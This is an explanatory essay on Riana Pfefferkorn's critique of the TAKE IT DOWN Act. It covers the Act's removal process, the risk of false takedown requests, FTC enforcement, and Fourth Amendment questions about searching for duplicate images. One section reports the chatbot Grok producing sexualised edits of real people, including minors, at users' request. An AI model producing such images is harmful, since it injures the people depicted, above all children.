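# Riana Pfefferkorn's critique of the TAKE IT DOWN Act on nonconsensual intimate deepfakes

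## What the TAKE IT DOWN Act does and why Pfefferkorn supports its aims

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) is a US federal law against nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning nude or sexually explicit pictures of an identifiable person shared without that person's consent. It covers both real pictures and deepfakes, which are realistic fakes made with artificial intelligence. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish such pictures or threaten to publish them. It also requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted or someone authorised to act for that person.

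Almost no one in Congress opposed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote the bill and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, co-led it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump's Desk*. The Senate passed it unanimously on 13 February 2025, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 on 28 April. Both votes against it came from Republicans, CBS News reported in *House passes "Take it Down Act"*. President Donald Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

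The objections came from outside, mostly from civil liberties and technology policy groups. One of the more careful critics is Riana Pfefferkorn, a lawyer and policy fellow at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI. Pfefferkorn has spent several years studying the law and practical handling of AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the current term for what federal statutes still call child pornography. This work includes a 2024 legal paper, *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, and a large interview study. Pfefferkorn has met with victims and wants the law to work.

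Pfefferkorn has made the critique in short pieces. Two posts on Techdirt, a technology policy blog, dated 15 and 18 September 2025, discuss government-ordered scanning at the pornography company Aylo. They are relevant to the Act but not about it. Hendrix (2026), *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'*, is an interview published on Tech Policy Press on 4 January 2026. A letter of 28 January 2026 to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines, appears in the Commission's *Public Comment* (2026). The fullest statement on the removal duties is *Hey Platforms* (Pfefferkorn, 2026), a Techdirt article of 19 May 2026, the day those duties took effect. In it, Pfefferkorn asked companies to publish figures on the requests they receive. Pfefferkorn also signed an open letter on the Act and encryption, which the Internet Society published.

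### Crimes for users, duties for platforms

The Act follows about twelve years of state laws against what people used to call revenge porn, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal summary for members of Congress. In 2022 Congress gave victims the right to sue in federal court, but whether that right covers deepfakes remains unsettled. The new Act's criminal provisions explicitly cover deepfakes. They apply to the people who post the content and took effect the day the Act was signed.

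The Act creates seven offences, which differ in the intent and harm they require. Publishing an intimate image of an adult carries up to two years in prison, and of a minor up to three. Threatening to publish a real image carries the same maximum as publishing it, while threatening to publish a fake carries up to 18 months if the target is an adult and 30 months if the target is a minor. Courts must also order anyone convicted of publishing to pay restitution and to forfeit the material and any proceeds. Under the Act, agreeing to the taking of a picture, or sending it to a partner, does not count as consent to its publication.

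The other half of the Act applies to platforms, which had a year to prepare. Since 19 May 2026, they have had to offer a removal process and explain it in plain language where users can find it. The Congressional Research Service identifies this half as the main difference between the Act and the state laws that courts have already upheld. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces these duties, has drafted warning letters for platforms that missed the deadline.

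Both halves of the Act depend on the term "intimate visual depiction". Congress took its definition from the 2022 law, codified as *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*. A picture qualifies if it shows an identifiable person's uncovered genitals, pubic area or anus, or an uncovered "post-pubescent female nipple"; sexual fluids on or coming from the person's body; or the person engaged in sexually explicit conduct. The drafters printed that last item as a sub-point under fluids, evidently by mistake, and the Congressional Research Service treats it as a separate category. The definition does not depend on whether a picture is humiliating or whether its maker meant it to be sexual.

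Under the Act, a "digital forgery" is an intimate visual depiction of an identifiable person that was created or altered with AI or other software and that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not tell from a real one. The sections on removal refer only to intimate visual depictions, but the better reading is that they cover digital forgeries too, because Congress defined a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. Pfefferkorn reads the Act this way. The Congressional Research Service also makes this argument, though it raises the possibility that a court might exempt deepfakes from the removal duties because those sections never use the term "digital forgery."

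A "covered platform" is a website, app or other online service that is open to the public and mainly provides a forum for users' content, such as a social network or video-sharing site. The term also includes any site that regularly publishes or hosts NCII as part of its business, whoever supplies the pictures. Congress exempted broadband providers, email, and sites that mostly carry material chosen by the operator, where comments or chat are incidental. Pfefferkorn gives Techdirt itself as an example of the last category, since it publishes articles and lets readers comment on them. A revenge porn site cannot use that last exemption by claiming to select its own content. It is less clear how the definition applies to private messaging.

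To start the 48-hour clock, a removal request must be in writing and contain four things:

- the signature, on paper or electronic, of the depicted person or an authorised agent;
- an identification of the image, with enough information for the platform to find it;
- a brief statement that the depicted person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform to judge;
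- contact details for that person or the agent.

The platform must then take the image down as soon as possible, and within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies".

### The Grok bikini pictures

The list of body parts leaves out a lot, as an episode from the winter of 2025–26 shows. On Christmas Eve 2025 Elon Musk announced that Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI, could now edit images and video. Users of his social network X began asking Grok to strip people in photographs down to bikinis. Hendrix cites a count by Reuters reporters, who found 102 such attempts in ten minutes, many of them aimed at young women. Grok produced the edit in about one case in five. On 28 December it generated and posted a picture of two girls in sexualised clothing, whose ages it later estimated at 12 to 16.

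In the ordinary case, Grok turns a photograph of a dressed woman into one of her in a bikini. The result is not an intimate visual depiction, because the swimsuit covers every body part on the list and the picture shows neither fluids nor sexual conduct. It also cannot be a digital forgery, however realistic it is, because a forgery must first be an intimate visual depiction. Under the Act, the user who posts it therefore commits no offence, and a platform that receives a request about it has no duty to act. Pfefferkorn likewise writes that bikini and lingerie pictures "technically don't meet the definition".

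Some of the edits are harder to classify. One user asked for a "very transparent" bikini. The statute requires an "uncovered" body part, so a court would have to decide whether a body part visible through cloth counts as uncovered. Fully nude edits plainly qualify if they look real. But even for those, X had no removal duty under the Act in January 2026, because that requirement would not take effect for another four months.

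Pfefferkorn made a similar point in *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*, published in the New York Times on 12 January 2026. She conceded that many of the pictures might not be illegal but noted that they had still caused outrage. The company responded to other kinds of pressure. In mid-January, Landers, Cuevas and Craig reported in *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* that Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines had banned the chatbot. By then X had announced that it would block edits that put people in revealing clothing in places where such edits are illegal, but the separate Grok Imagine app continued to produce explicit images.

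Pfefferkorn has not asked Congress to widen the Act's definition, and there is a decent reason to leave it alone. A moderator with 48 hours to act can check a picture against a list of body parts, whereas a rule against "sexualised" pictures would open any beach photograph to dispute. Pfefferkorn still expects people to send removal requests for bikini deepfakes, and wants platforms to state whether they will take such pictures down under the Act or under their own terms of service.

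### What victims fear

Pfefferkorn's case for the Act rests more on getting pictures offline than on punishing offenders. In *Hey Platforms*, after describing how people might abuse the removal process, she draws on her own research to argue that the requirements "have the potential to do a lot of good".

That research is *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a study that Shelby Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Sunny Liu published at Stanford on 29 May 2025, ten days after Trump signed the Act. Much of it concerns "nudify" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic fake nude. The apps require no skill, and some users are schoolchildren who target classmates. The team interviewed 52 people between June 2024 and February 2025 and collected documents from four public school districts. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*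 lists the main findings: nobody knows how common these incidents are in schools, most schools do not discuss the apps with students, and some schools have handled incidents badly.

Pfefferkorn's July policy brief, *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), lists the 52 participants by role. They included nine employees of nongovernmental organisations, eight staff at online platforms, eight providers of online training for schools, seven academics and six current or former police officers. There were also four state legislators and aides, three staff of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (the US clearinghouse for abuse reports) and two federal employees. The rest were two victims, one victim's parent, one victim's lawyer and one teacher.

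The victims described lasting damage. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that young people miss school after such an incident, so their grades suffer, and drop activities they used to enjoy. Victims often said they feared the picture would follow them through life, and that a college admissions officer, an employer or a new friend would look them up, find the image, and not know whether it was real.

That last worry explains why removal matters so much. A victim can tell classmates that a picture is fake, but she can't tell a stranger who searches her name years later and never mentions what came up. The only thing that helps then is for the search to turn up nothing, so the site hosting the picture has to delete it soon, before others copy it elsewhere. If platforms have to take the images down on request and keep them down, Pfefferkorn writes, that "may help assuage those fears". She is right to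 be cautious, because every interview took place before the Act existed and nobody in the study could report on how removal under it feels.

Interviews with two victims, a parent and a lawyer are also thin evidence for a claim about victims in general. Both victims were children when someone made the pictures, which were deepfakes. Pfefferkorn extends the point to adults and to real images, which seems reasonable but goes beyond what the interviews can support. Surveys give some wider support. Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), and 84 percent said that deepfake nudes cause harm, with damage to reputation among the reasons. CSBA's *New survey highlights teen struggles with AI-generated sexually explicit material* reports on a Common Sense Media survey of more than 1,300 US teenagers, of whom 67 percent feared becoming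 the victim of a deepfake. Some had already pulled back from online life, with 30 percent making their accounts private and 9 percent deleting accounts. The worry is common, but the surveys didn't measure the fear of being looked up separately or test whether a removal law reduces it.

Pfefferkorn also supports the Act because it requires something platforms mostly know how to do. Some have taken part since 2021 in a voluntary scheme for removing NCII. Nearly all of them remove copyrighted material after a complaint, because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 shields them from liability if they do. Victims of NCII have used that notice-and-takedown system for years, "by hook or by crook" as Pfefferkorn put it to Hendrix, although Congress never meant it for them. The voluntary scheme doesn't help someone whose picture is on a site that never joined. The Act makes removal mandatory,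 and Pfefferkorn expected most large companies to be preparing for it, with xAI as a possible exception.

### What removal cannot do

Even if nobody abused the removal process, it would still leave large gaps. Pfefferkorn calls the burden on victims undeniable, since a platform need not act until the depicted person or an agent finds the picture and reports it. After the removal duties took effect, victims and their families made the same complaint in a news report that To Vima carried. They added that the law does not deal with some kinds of group chat or with copies saved to phones. Saved copies matter a great deal to a fifteen-year-old whose classmates already have the picture, but they matter to someone who fears a future employer's search only if they are posted again.

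Pfefferkorn does not think Congress could simply have shifted this burden to the platforms. CSAM is illegal whatever the child may have agreed to, so a platform that recognises it can act at once. A nude picture of an adult may be NCII, or it may be lawful pornography that the person made and posted willingly, and the two can look identical. The difference is consent, and Pfefferkorn concedes that a report from the person in the picture may be the only way for a platform to be sure that consent is missing.

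The number of possible images makes the burden heavier. Platforms are good at catching pictures they have seen before through hash matching, in which software computes a digital fingerprint for each upload and compares it with the fingerprints of known images. But a nudify app can turn one school photograph into any number of fake nudes, each new to the system. Pfefferkorn described the possibilities to Hendrix as "infinite permutations". Platform staff had told her they were fairly happy with their tools for detecting unseen material, but she regards that as a separate and harder problem. The Act's duty on copies covers only known identical ones, so a victim who gets one picture removed may have to find and report the next, and whoever is making them can work much faster than she can.

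By the time anyone files a removal request, the picture is already public and people have seen it. When Hendrix asked what she would say to a victim, Pfefferkorn called it a difficult question and said that victims have far fewer options after the fact than there are beforehand. She suggested that they look into state law and the voluntary removal schemes, and that they not accept the shame. Stanford HAI's *How Do We Protect Children in the Age of AI?* (2025) reports that she concluded prevention is the best way to stop deepfake nudes.

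Pfefferkorn applies that thought to the companies that build image models in her New York Times article, where she asks Congress for a legal safe harbour so that developers can test in good faith whether a model will produce CSAM. They now hesitate to run such tests because federal law makes no exception for research. The blog Pixel Envy, in *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, agreed with the proposal but doubted that xAI had much interest in a safer model, and a safe harbour does little if a company does not want to test.

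## How the 48-hour removal process could be abused

Pfefferkorn expects people to use the removal process against lawful material. Civil society groups warned Congress about this while it was considering the bill, and in her view Congress ignored them. Her own version of the argument, in *Hey Platforms*, takes up one short paragraph, because other writers on Techdirt had already made the case at length. It has five premises:

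- Forty-eight hours is very little time to judge a request.
- The Act gives a user whose post disappears no right to appeal or to get the post back.
- Someone who files a request in bad faith faces no penalty under the Act.
- A platform that takes down lawful material is immune from liability for doing so.
- A platform that leaves unlawful material up may have to answer to the FTC.

Pfefferkorn concludes that platforms will "remove first, ask questions never". Sending a false request takes almost no effort, and only the platform can refuse it, which puts the platform at legal risk.

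This reading of the statute is mostly right, but it omits some qualifying words. The full text, in PolicyRisk's *Notice and Removal of Nonconsensual Intimate Visual Depictions*, gives immunity only for removal in "good faith", based on facts that make the unlawful publication "apparent". The FTC can act only against a failure to "reasonably comply". So a platform that deletes everything without looking might lose its immunity, and one that checks a request carefully but decides wrongly might still have complied.

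The limit on immunity probably won't change much, because platforms face little legal risk from users whose posts they delete. Pfefferkorn noted in September 2025 that the Supreme Court treats a platform's choices about what to display as protected speech, and that people who sue platforms for not following their own content policies mostly lose. The words "reasonably comply" could matter more, but a company that relies on them can't be sure how the FTC, and then a court, will interpret them.

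### A false request, step by step

Suppose a photographer posts a nude portrait of an adult model on a social network that allows nudity. The model signed a release and is happy with the picture, but a stranger dislikes it and wants it removed.

The stranger opens the platform's removal form, which doesn't require an account. The FTC's business guide advises platforms to accept requests from people without one and suggests linking to the form directly from the picture. Like Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, the form asks for the four items listed in the Act. The stranger types the model's name, pastes in the picture's web address, writes that she never agreed to publication and gives an email address created that morning. The Act doesn't require proof of identity or of authority to act for someone else, so the stranger could pose as either the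 model or her agent.

A moderator now has 48 hours to act on the request. She can see that the woman in the picture is nude and identifiable, so it fits the definition. She can't see the release, which the photographer has on file. She could write to the photographer, but the Act doesn't require her to, and the deadline isn't extended while she waits for an answer. She could ask the requester for identification, but a real victim may well balk at sending a passport scan to the site that is hosting her nude picture.

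So the moderator deletes the portrait. The platform must also look for known identical copies, and may therefore remove the model's own post of the same picture. In its guide, the FTC advises platforms to tell the requester whether the picture was removed and, if it wasn't, why. The guide doesn't cover notifying the person who posted the picture, appeals or false requests. Unless the platform has its own appeals process, the photographer has to look for a claim under some other law against a stranger whose real name nobody knows.

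The trick works less well if the portrait is on the model's own verified account, because a request in her name would look odd when she could delete the post herself. The stranger would then have to claim that the account was impersonating her, which a platform can check.

### What a refusal costs

The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's warning letters. To illustrate the incentive, not to estimate the real risk, suppose a moderator is almost sure a removal request is false but sees a 1 percent chance that leaving the picture up will bring the full penalty. The expected cost of refusing is 0.01 × $53,088, or about $531. Removing the picture in good faith carries no liability. If the picture is worth a dollar to the platform, removal is cheaper whenever the chance of the penalty is above roughly 1 in 53,000.

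For an ordinary refusal to remove a picture, a 1 percent chance of a penalty is surely too high an estimate. The picture has to actually be nonconsensual, the victim has to complain, the FTC has to pick that complaint out of all the others, and a court has to find that the platform failed to reasonably comply. The penalty provision that the FTC cites also requires that the company knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the rule. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the expected cost falls to about $5. That is still close to the cost of a few minutes of a moderator's time, so even a remote threat of a penalty can make careful review seem like a waste of money.

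The Congressional Research Service points out that the Act doesn't settle whether a platform could use Section 230 as a defence against the FTC. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects platforms from many claims over what their users post. Companies have tried that defence against the agency before, with mixed results.

A platform's incentive to check removal requests also depends on its business. A site that earns its money from adult performers will lose them if it deletes their work whenever anyone asks, so it has a reason to check. A general social network has very little reason to check, because it mostly regards nudity as a nuisance.

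### The comparison with copyright

The DMCA also relies on notices from people outside the platform, but Congress built in protections for the user who posted the material.

| | DMCA | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for removal | "expeditiously" | 48 hours |
| Authority to complain | complainant affirms it under penalty of perjury | signature, no oath |
| Telling the poster | a condition of the platform's immunity for removing the material | no requirement |
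| Restoring the material | 10 to 14 business days after a counter-notice, unless the complainant sues | no requirement |
| Knowing misrepresentation | liability for damages | no penalty in the Act |

A counter-notice is a sworn statement from the poster that the removal was a mistake. In the photographer's case, it would restore the portrait in two or three weeks unless the stranger was willing to sue under a false name.

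These protections work much less well in practice than in theory. In Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026), Mike Masnick describes how a false copyright notice briefly took down a news story about a search-marketing firm, and complains that restoring material through a counter-notice is slow and uncertain. In *Forget smear campaigns. Politicians now use copyright law to scrub the truth* (2026), Butler accuses politicians of using copyright notices to remove critical news from search results. Both accounts are anecdotal, and both writers are arguing a case.

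Copyright law's rule against misrepresentation in takedown notices is weak because it covers only people who lie deliberately, and they can use false names to avoid being identified. In *Lenz v. Universal Music*, a federal appeals court held that a copyright owner who sincerely but wrongly believes a use is unlawful isn't liable.

Even if Congress had copied the DMCA's rules, false requests would still have got through. Copying the counter-notice would also have hurt victims. A man who posted pictures of his ex-girlfriend could swear that she had agreed, and the platform would put them back unless she filed a lawsuit within about two weeks. In *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), law student Minhua Li suggests that Congress may have left out the counter-notice on purpose, to spare victims a second injury, but still expects bad-faith complainants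 to exploit its absence.

A better fix would be to allow appeals to the platform, with the picture staying down until someone decides. That would have helped the photographer without giving the ex-boyfriend a way to harm his victim. The lack of a penalty for deliberately false requests is harder to defend, because in principle a penalty wouldn't threaten an honest victim. The best argument for leaving it out is that a wealthy abuser could use it to threaten her with a lawsuit.

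### Trump, the FTC and lawful nudity

Pfefferkorn thinks the process is especially dangerous under the present administration. One of her reasons is that Trump vowed to use the Act against unflattering speech about himself. He made the remark in his address to Congress on 4 March 2025, almost eleven weeks before he signed the Act. After promising to sign the bill, he added, "I'm going to use that bill for myself, too, if you don't mind," and said that nobody gets treated worse online (CNN, 2025).

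Lima-Strong (2025), in *What Trump Said On Tech At His Address to a Joint Session*, reported the remark the next day and thought it might give the law's critics legal arguments against it. The digital rights group EFF quoted the remark as a sign of how powerful people would use a bill with "essentially no safeguards".

The chamber laughed at Trump's remark, which didn't mention intimate pictures, so "vow" is a strong word for it. Most unflattering speech about a president is also outside the Act, and any moderator can see that a hostile article contains no nudity. The harder case is a realistic nude deepfake made as satire. The criminal offence for images of adults has an exception for matters of public concern, but the removal duties have no such exception, so a platform could have to remove a picture on request even if publishing it was legal. A platform that refused a request from Trump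 could be fined by an agency whose heads he appoints.

Pfefferkorn's other reason is the people running that agency. By May 2026 the FTC had two commissioners, both Republicans, after Trump fired the Democrats (illegally, in Pfefferkorn's view). Before becoming chairman, Andrew Ferguson promised to fight "wokeness" and "the trans agenda". The other commissioner, Mark Meador, told the Washington Examiner that the agency's settlement with Pornhub's owner was only "the first step", and described even consensual pornography as a grave threat to children. Pfefferkorn concludes that queer and trans people and sex workers have the most to lose. They post a good deal of lawful nudity, which a moderator can't tell from NCII by looking.

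The FTC's conduct elsewhere gives her argument some support. Techdirt reported that in June 2026 the agency sued a transgender health nonprofit, a month after a federal court had found its investigation of the group unconstitutional. The case is unrelated to the removal duties, but it suggests that a court defeat may not stop this FTC. The Act also extends the agency's reach to nonprofit platforms, which it can't normally regulate, so a volunteer-run forum for trans people could have to deal with the FTC for the first time.

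Under the Act, the FTC cannot order a platform to remove a particular picture unless someone has requested its removal. The political danger is that the agency could choose which refusals to punish based on its preferences, and that platforms could delete content because they are guessing at those preferences.

### What supporters can answer

The Act's definition leaves out nearly all journalism and political argument, so supporters can fairly call it narrow and reject the more sweeping warnings about censorship. But the definition doesn't protect people whose lawful work is nude pictures, and platforms that delete reported images before checking them will also remove pictures outside the definition, such as bikini pictures.

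Supporters have a good case that the Act's criminal offences are constitutional. The Congressional Research Service notes that the highest courts of six states (Illinois, Indiana, Minnesota, Nebraska, Texas and Vermont) have upheld state laws against publishing intimate images without consent. Most of those courts applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test for a law that restricts speech. The Act's criminal offences share features with those laws, such as demanding standards of intent and exceptions for matters of public concern, but its removal duties have neither. A court could also apply strict scrutiny to the removal duties, and would then ask whether Congress could have protected victims with less damage to lawful speech. Adding an appeals process would be an obvious way to do that.

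The supporters' best argument is that X left reported nude images up when no law required it to remove them. In 2024, Li Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X. They reported half as copyright infringement and half under the company's own policy against nonconsensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, but had removed none of the others after three weeks.

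The test covered only 50 pictures on one site, and it predates the legal duty X has been under since May 2026. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that victims should have gone on relying on company policy. It also fits Pfefferkorn's prediction well. Where the law put X at risk, X removed everything the researchers reported, and a process that removes every reported picture may not be checking whether the reports are valid.

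### Publishing the figures

In *Hey Platforms*, Pfefferkorn writes that the 48-hour removal process might be really helpful to victims, wildly abused, or both, and that only the platforms will know. She proposes that they cover the Act in their transparency reports, the statistics on removals and government demands that large companies have published voluntarily since Google began in 2010. Congress could then use the figures to fix the law.

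Pfefferkorn wants to know how many removal requests a platform receives and what share it refuses as invalid. Neither number reveals much alone. A platform that grants 99 percent of requests may be getting almost all of them from real victims, or it may have stopped checking them. The number of removals it later reversed would help distinguish these cases, but only if people can appeal, so she also asks whether they can.

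Pfefferkorn also asks platforms to publish their average time to removal, though she jokes that none will unless it is under 48 hours. A very short average would be good news for victims, but it would also suggest that nobody is investigating the requests. Comparing the number of requests with the number of people they concern would show whether a surge in requests came from many victims or from a few people with many pictures each.

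Pfefferkorn wants platforms to name the companies that file removal requests on other people's behalf and to count their requests. She predicts that this kind of filing will become a growth industry. Such companies could spare victims a lot of miserable work, but they could also misuse the process to remove material that merely embarrasses their clients, as some reputation managers do with copyright notices. The figures on these companies may turn out to be the most useful, because a company with an unusually high share of refused or reversed requests would stand out.

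Pfefferkorn's policy questions include how a platform judges whether a request is valid and whether repeated requests against an account lead to a ban. If they do, a few false requests could get a performer banned. She also asks how platforms count an image that several laws cover. A teenager's nude selfie could be counted as a request under the Act, as CSAM, as a copyright claim or as a breach of the site's rules. If two platforms count it differently, their published figures won't be comparable.

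Her proposal has an obvious weakness because nothing obliges platforms to publish the figures, and careless platforms have the most to hide. A reversal rate also misses everyone who never noticed the deletion or didn't bother to appeal. Even so, publishing the figures would take little extra work for companies that already compile such reports, and without them both sides are mostly arguing from the text of the statute.

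### The record since May 2026

So far, the FTC has acted mostly by letter. In the week before the deadline, Ferguson wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, Reddit, Discord and X, to remind them of their duties. In its *TIDA Stakeholder Letter*, which closely follows the business guide, the FTC asks platforms to give every request a tracking number. The law firm Wiley observed in *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* that such advice goes beyond the plain text of the statute. The additions help the person making the request but not the person who posted the picture.

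The FTC began enforcement on 19 May and opened a complaints website, TakeItDown.ftc.gov (FTC, 2026). In letters dated 20 May, it warned 12 companies that offer nudify tools and appeared to have no removal process (FTC, 2026). The letters make no formal finding of a violation and give each company 48 hours to contact the agency.

Four months later, the FTC was still inviting complaints in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), an alert of 23 September. The agency does not appear to have brought a case against any platform under the Act. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a campaign group that lobbied for the law, is still pleased with progress. Its *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026) reports the first seizures of web domains under the Act. Seizing a domain is a blunt measure against a whole site and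 has little bearing on how a social network handles a doubtful request.

The early targets are not the ones Pfefferkorn feared, but they are weak evidence of how the agency will use the law later. A nudify site with no removal process is about as unsympathetic as a defendant can be, and civil liberties groups are unlikely to object to action against it. An agency with a wider agenda might well start with such a defendant, as she argued this one had with Pornhub's owner.

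No documented case of someone abusing the process seems to have surfaced. Given how confidently critics predicted abuse, that is some evidence against their prediction, but it is weak. The FTC's website takes complaints about platforms that failed to remove a picture or have no removal process. It isn't set up for complaints from, say, a photographer whose lawful picture was taken down, so the government's records will overrepresent failures to remove pictures, however common wrongful removals are.

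The remaining source is the platforms' own numbers. Pfefferkorn acknowledged that reports for the first half of 2026 might come too soon, with the process only six weeks old by the end of June, and asked for figures by the end of the year. For a company that reports every six months, the first full period under the Act runs from July to December 2026, so the report on it can't appear before 2027.

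## Duplicate removal, scanning and encrypted services

The text that the U.S. Congress passed gives a platform 48 hours after receiving a valid removal request to delete the reported picture and "make reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". Pfefferkorn doubts that the requirement to remove copies is constitutional.

The Act doesn't define "reasonable efforts", and Perkins Coie's *Another Take Take It Down Act* points out that the Act contains no limiting principle either. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* still listed the phrase among the uncertain parts of the law in June 2026, after the duty took effect.

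"Known" is harder to interpret. It could mean copies that the platform already knows it has, which would require no search. Or it could mean any copy of a picture that the platform now knows about, which would require one. The word "identify" supports the second reading, since nobody needs to identify a copy they already know about. The FTC reads the Act this way too, and says in its business guide that platforms must find duplicates and that victims don't have to report each one.

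### How platforms find copies

Hash matching finds copies of a picture by comparing digital fingerprints, or hashes, and how many copies it finds depends on the kind of hash a platform uses. Cryptographic hashes match only if two files are identical byte for byte, so cropping a picture or saving it at lower quality prevents a match. A perceptual hash, such as the one Microsoft's PhotoDNA produces, records roughly how light and dark are distributed across the picture, so a resized copy gets a hash close to the original's. The platform decides how close two hashes must be to count as a match.

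It isn't clear whether a resized copy is "identical" under the Act. If it isn't, anyone can get around the removal requirement by resizing or cropping the image, so a platform that wants to help victims will use perceptual hashes and accept some false matches.

Neither kind of hash detects a new fake of the same victim, because the body, pose and lighting may differ from those in the reported image. To catch it, a platform would need software that detects nudity and recognises the victim's face. The Act doesn't require such software, which would be far more intrusive than looking for copies.

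Hash matching also ignores context. EFF warned that automated filters for duplicates are notorious for flagging lawful material, including commentary and news reporting. The FTC suggests that platforms share their hashes with StopNCII.org for images of adults, and with a similar service for images of minors, so that other sites can block the same pictures. That would spare real victims much work. But if a platform grants a false request without checking it and then shares the hash, other sites could block a lawful picture too.

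The duty to remove copies seems to end once the platform has searched for them. The Act does not clearly require a platform to block a copy that someone uploads a month later, and the FTC only asks companies to "consider" using hashes for this. Pfefferkorn's hope that platforms will keep pictures down therefore depends partly on whether they choose to block later copies.

### The constitutional doubt

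In May 2026 Pfefferkorn wrote that she had "some qualms about the constitutionality" of the duplicate requirement but left the explanation for another post, which she had not published on Techdirt by the end of June. Federal law requires platforms to report CSAM they find but not to search for it, and she wrote that the constitutional reasons for that limit also trouble her here.

The reporting statute in the U.S. Code (2022) states that it does not require companies to monitor their users. The Congressional Research Service's *The Fourth Amendment and the Internet* explains that companies have no obligation to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for the material. The reason is the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable government searches. Pfefferkorn made that argument at length in September 2025, in her posts about Aylo, the owner of Pornhub.

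The FTC and Utah's consumer protection agency accused Aylo of hosting thousands of pieces of CSAM and nonconsensual pornography while claiming to ban both. In a settlement that a federal judge approved on 8 September 2025, Aylo agreed to pay Utah $5 million, and another $10 million if it breaks the terms. It must also check sexually explicit uploads for CSAM and NCII before anyone can view them, partly by comparing them with fingerprints of known material. Pfefferkorn reads this as an order to scan every upload. She concedes in a footnote that it might require less, but asks what else it could mean.

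Applied to the Act, her argument would probably run as follows. This is a reconstruction, since she hasn't written it out herself.

1. The Fourth Amendment doesn't apply to a private company that searches its users' files for its own reasons. But the government can't avoid the amendment by making a company search on its behalf. A company that searches under compulsion counts as a government agent.
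2. The Act compels platforms to search for copies, and the FTC can seek civil penalties from those that don't.
3. A government search usually needs a warrant, which a platform has no power to get.
4. A court may therefore suppress whatever the search turned up, along with any later evidence it led to. That makes the person who posted the copy harder to convict.

Even if a court accepted all of this and kept the evidence out of a criminal trial, the victim's picture would stay down. That ruling wouldn't necessarily invalidate the duty to remove duplicates, and if a court did strike down that duty, the Act has a clause that preserves the rest of the law.

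The damage would mainly be to cases involving children. The Act doesn't require platforms to tell the police about intimate images of adults, so searching for copies of one will seldom lead to a prosecution. But if the image shows a child, the copies may be CSAM. If they are, the platform must report them to the national clearinghouse, which makes the reports available to the police. The person who posted a copy could then argue that the Act forced the platform to search for it.

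That argument would be weaker against a platform that has scanned for years, because the platform can tell the court that it would have searched anyway. In a March 2022 post on the EARN IT Act, a bill meant to push platforms to do more about CSAM, Pfefferkorn argued that the trouble would come from companies that began scanning only because of the law. Courts rely heavily on what a company swears about its own motives, and a company that resents the law has no reason to say it scanned by choice. In September 2025, she predicted that the TAKE IT DOWN Act would lead more platforms to start scanning for known NCII.

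Courts have often sided with the government on this question. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), the Ninth Circuit rejected a defendant's argument that two federal statutes, including the one on reporting CSAM, had turned companies' searches into government action. But the reporting statute expressly disclaims any duty to monitor, while the TAKE IT DOWN Act has no such disclaimer and requires platforms to make efforts to identify copies. According to *Online Service Providers and Child Exploitation*, a paper on the doctrine, it is often unclear when a company becomes a government agent. A statutory duty to search would make it easier to argue that a company has become one.

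### Public posts and private files

The best objection to this argument is that people can't expect much privacy in what they post publicly. A police officer can look at a public post without a warrant, so it is hard to see why a platform's software would need one.

Pfefferkorn faced a version of this objection after her first posts on Aylo, when readers pointed out that the settlement requires uploaders to tick a box waiving any privacy rights in their files. She replied that such a waiver might not hold up, citing the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who argues that private contracts can't define Fourth Amendment rights. Courts have given that view some support. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the court in *Lowers* held that terms of service may reduce a user's expectation of privacy but don't eliminate it. The government therefore acted unlawfully when it opened the files without a warrant,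 but the conviction survived because later steps had separated the evidence from the search.

But Pfefferkorn also conceded that the wording of the waiver might not matter. The deciding fact might be that the uploader meant the file to appear on a public porn site, rather than attaching it to a private email or saving it in private cloud storage. The Fourth Amendment argument therefore looks weak for most of the pictures that victims will report under the Act, because those pictures will be public.

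The constitutional objection is much stronger if platforms have to search private messages, closed groups or stored files for copies. The Act's removal process applies to a picture "published on the covered platform", but the clause on copies doesn't repeat the word "published". A court could read the same limit into that clause. A platform could also search only its public posts and argue that this was a reasonable effort, which would avoid most of the constitutional problem.

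Supporters could also reply that looking for copies of one reported picture is much narrower than checking every upload, as Aylo must. The software does have a narrower target, but it still has to compare the picture's hash with the hashes of files belonging to people who are not suspected of anything.

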